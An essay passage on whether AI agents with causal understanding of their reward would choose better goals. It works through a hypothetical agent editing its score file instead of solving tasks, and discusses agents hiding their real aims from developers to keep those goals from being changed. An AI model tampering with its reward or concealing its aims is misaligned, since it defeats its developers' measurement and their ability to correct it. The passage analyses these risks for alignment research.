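In most of this work, the developers rather than the AI agent do the causal reasoning. They draw the diagram, name the features to ignore and adjust the reward model. This is evidence that causal understanding helps people give machines better goals, but much weaker evidence that a machine with its own causal understanding would choose better goals itself.

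### When an agent understands its own reward

An agent could in principle do this reasoning for itself. If it understood that ratings depend partly on the quality of an answer and partly on a tired rater's liking for flattery, it could work out which part its developers cared about. But an agent with this understanding would also know that a program turns the rating into a score and a computer stores it. It would then know that it could alter its reward directly, which researchers call reward tampering.

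Suppose an agent gets a score of 1 for solving a programming task and 0 otherwise. It would solve the task 80% of the time if it tried. It discovers that it could instead edit the file that holds the score, which would succeed 95% of the time.

| What the agent aims at | Expected value of trying the task | Expected value of editing the file |
|---|---|---|
| A solved task | 0.80 | 0 |
| A high recorded score | 0.80 | 0.95 |

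Both agents use the same causal model to make opposite choices, as Richens and Everitt's theorem implies. An agent that didn't know about the file would try the task whichever aim it had, so here a better causal model makes one of the agents behave worse.

Developers may be unable to tell which aim their training has produced. As long as the agent can't reach the file and the scores are accurate, both agents solve the same tasks and receive the same rewards, just as the coin and the end of the level coincided in the video game. A causal reward model makes the score a more accurate measure of the answer, but it doesn't remove the problem, because tampering bypasses the measurement. Developers can protect the file or punish attempts to edit it, but like a contract, this changes the consequences without changing the agent's aim. An agent with a better causal model than its developers may find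 a way to tamper that they have missed.

Causal understanding could also make a mistaken aim harder to correct. Bostrom argues that most agents have a reason to prevent changes to their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. An agent can act on this reason only if it understands its training, and one that does might hide its real aim from the developers until they stop looking for it.

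Railton suggests that agents should be somewhat uncertain about the goals people give them, so that they pay attention to evidence of harm, bias or malfunction and can ask for advice. An agent designed this way could treat its score as evidence of what people want. It would then have little reason to edit the file, because it could learn nothing from a forged score, and it could use its knowledge of raters' weaknesses to interpret their ratings correctly. But it would look for that evidence only if it already aimed to do what people want, and developers would have to instil that aim through some kind of training before they could rely on it.
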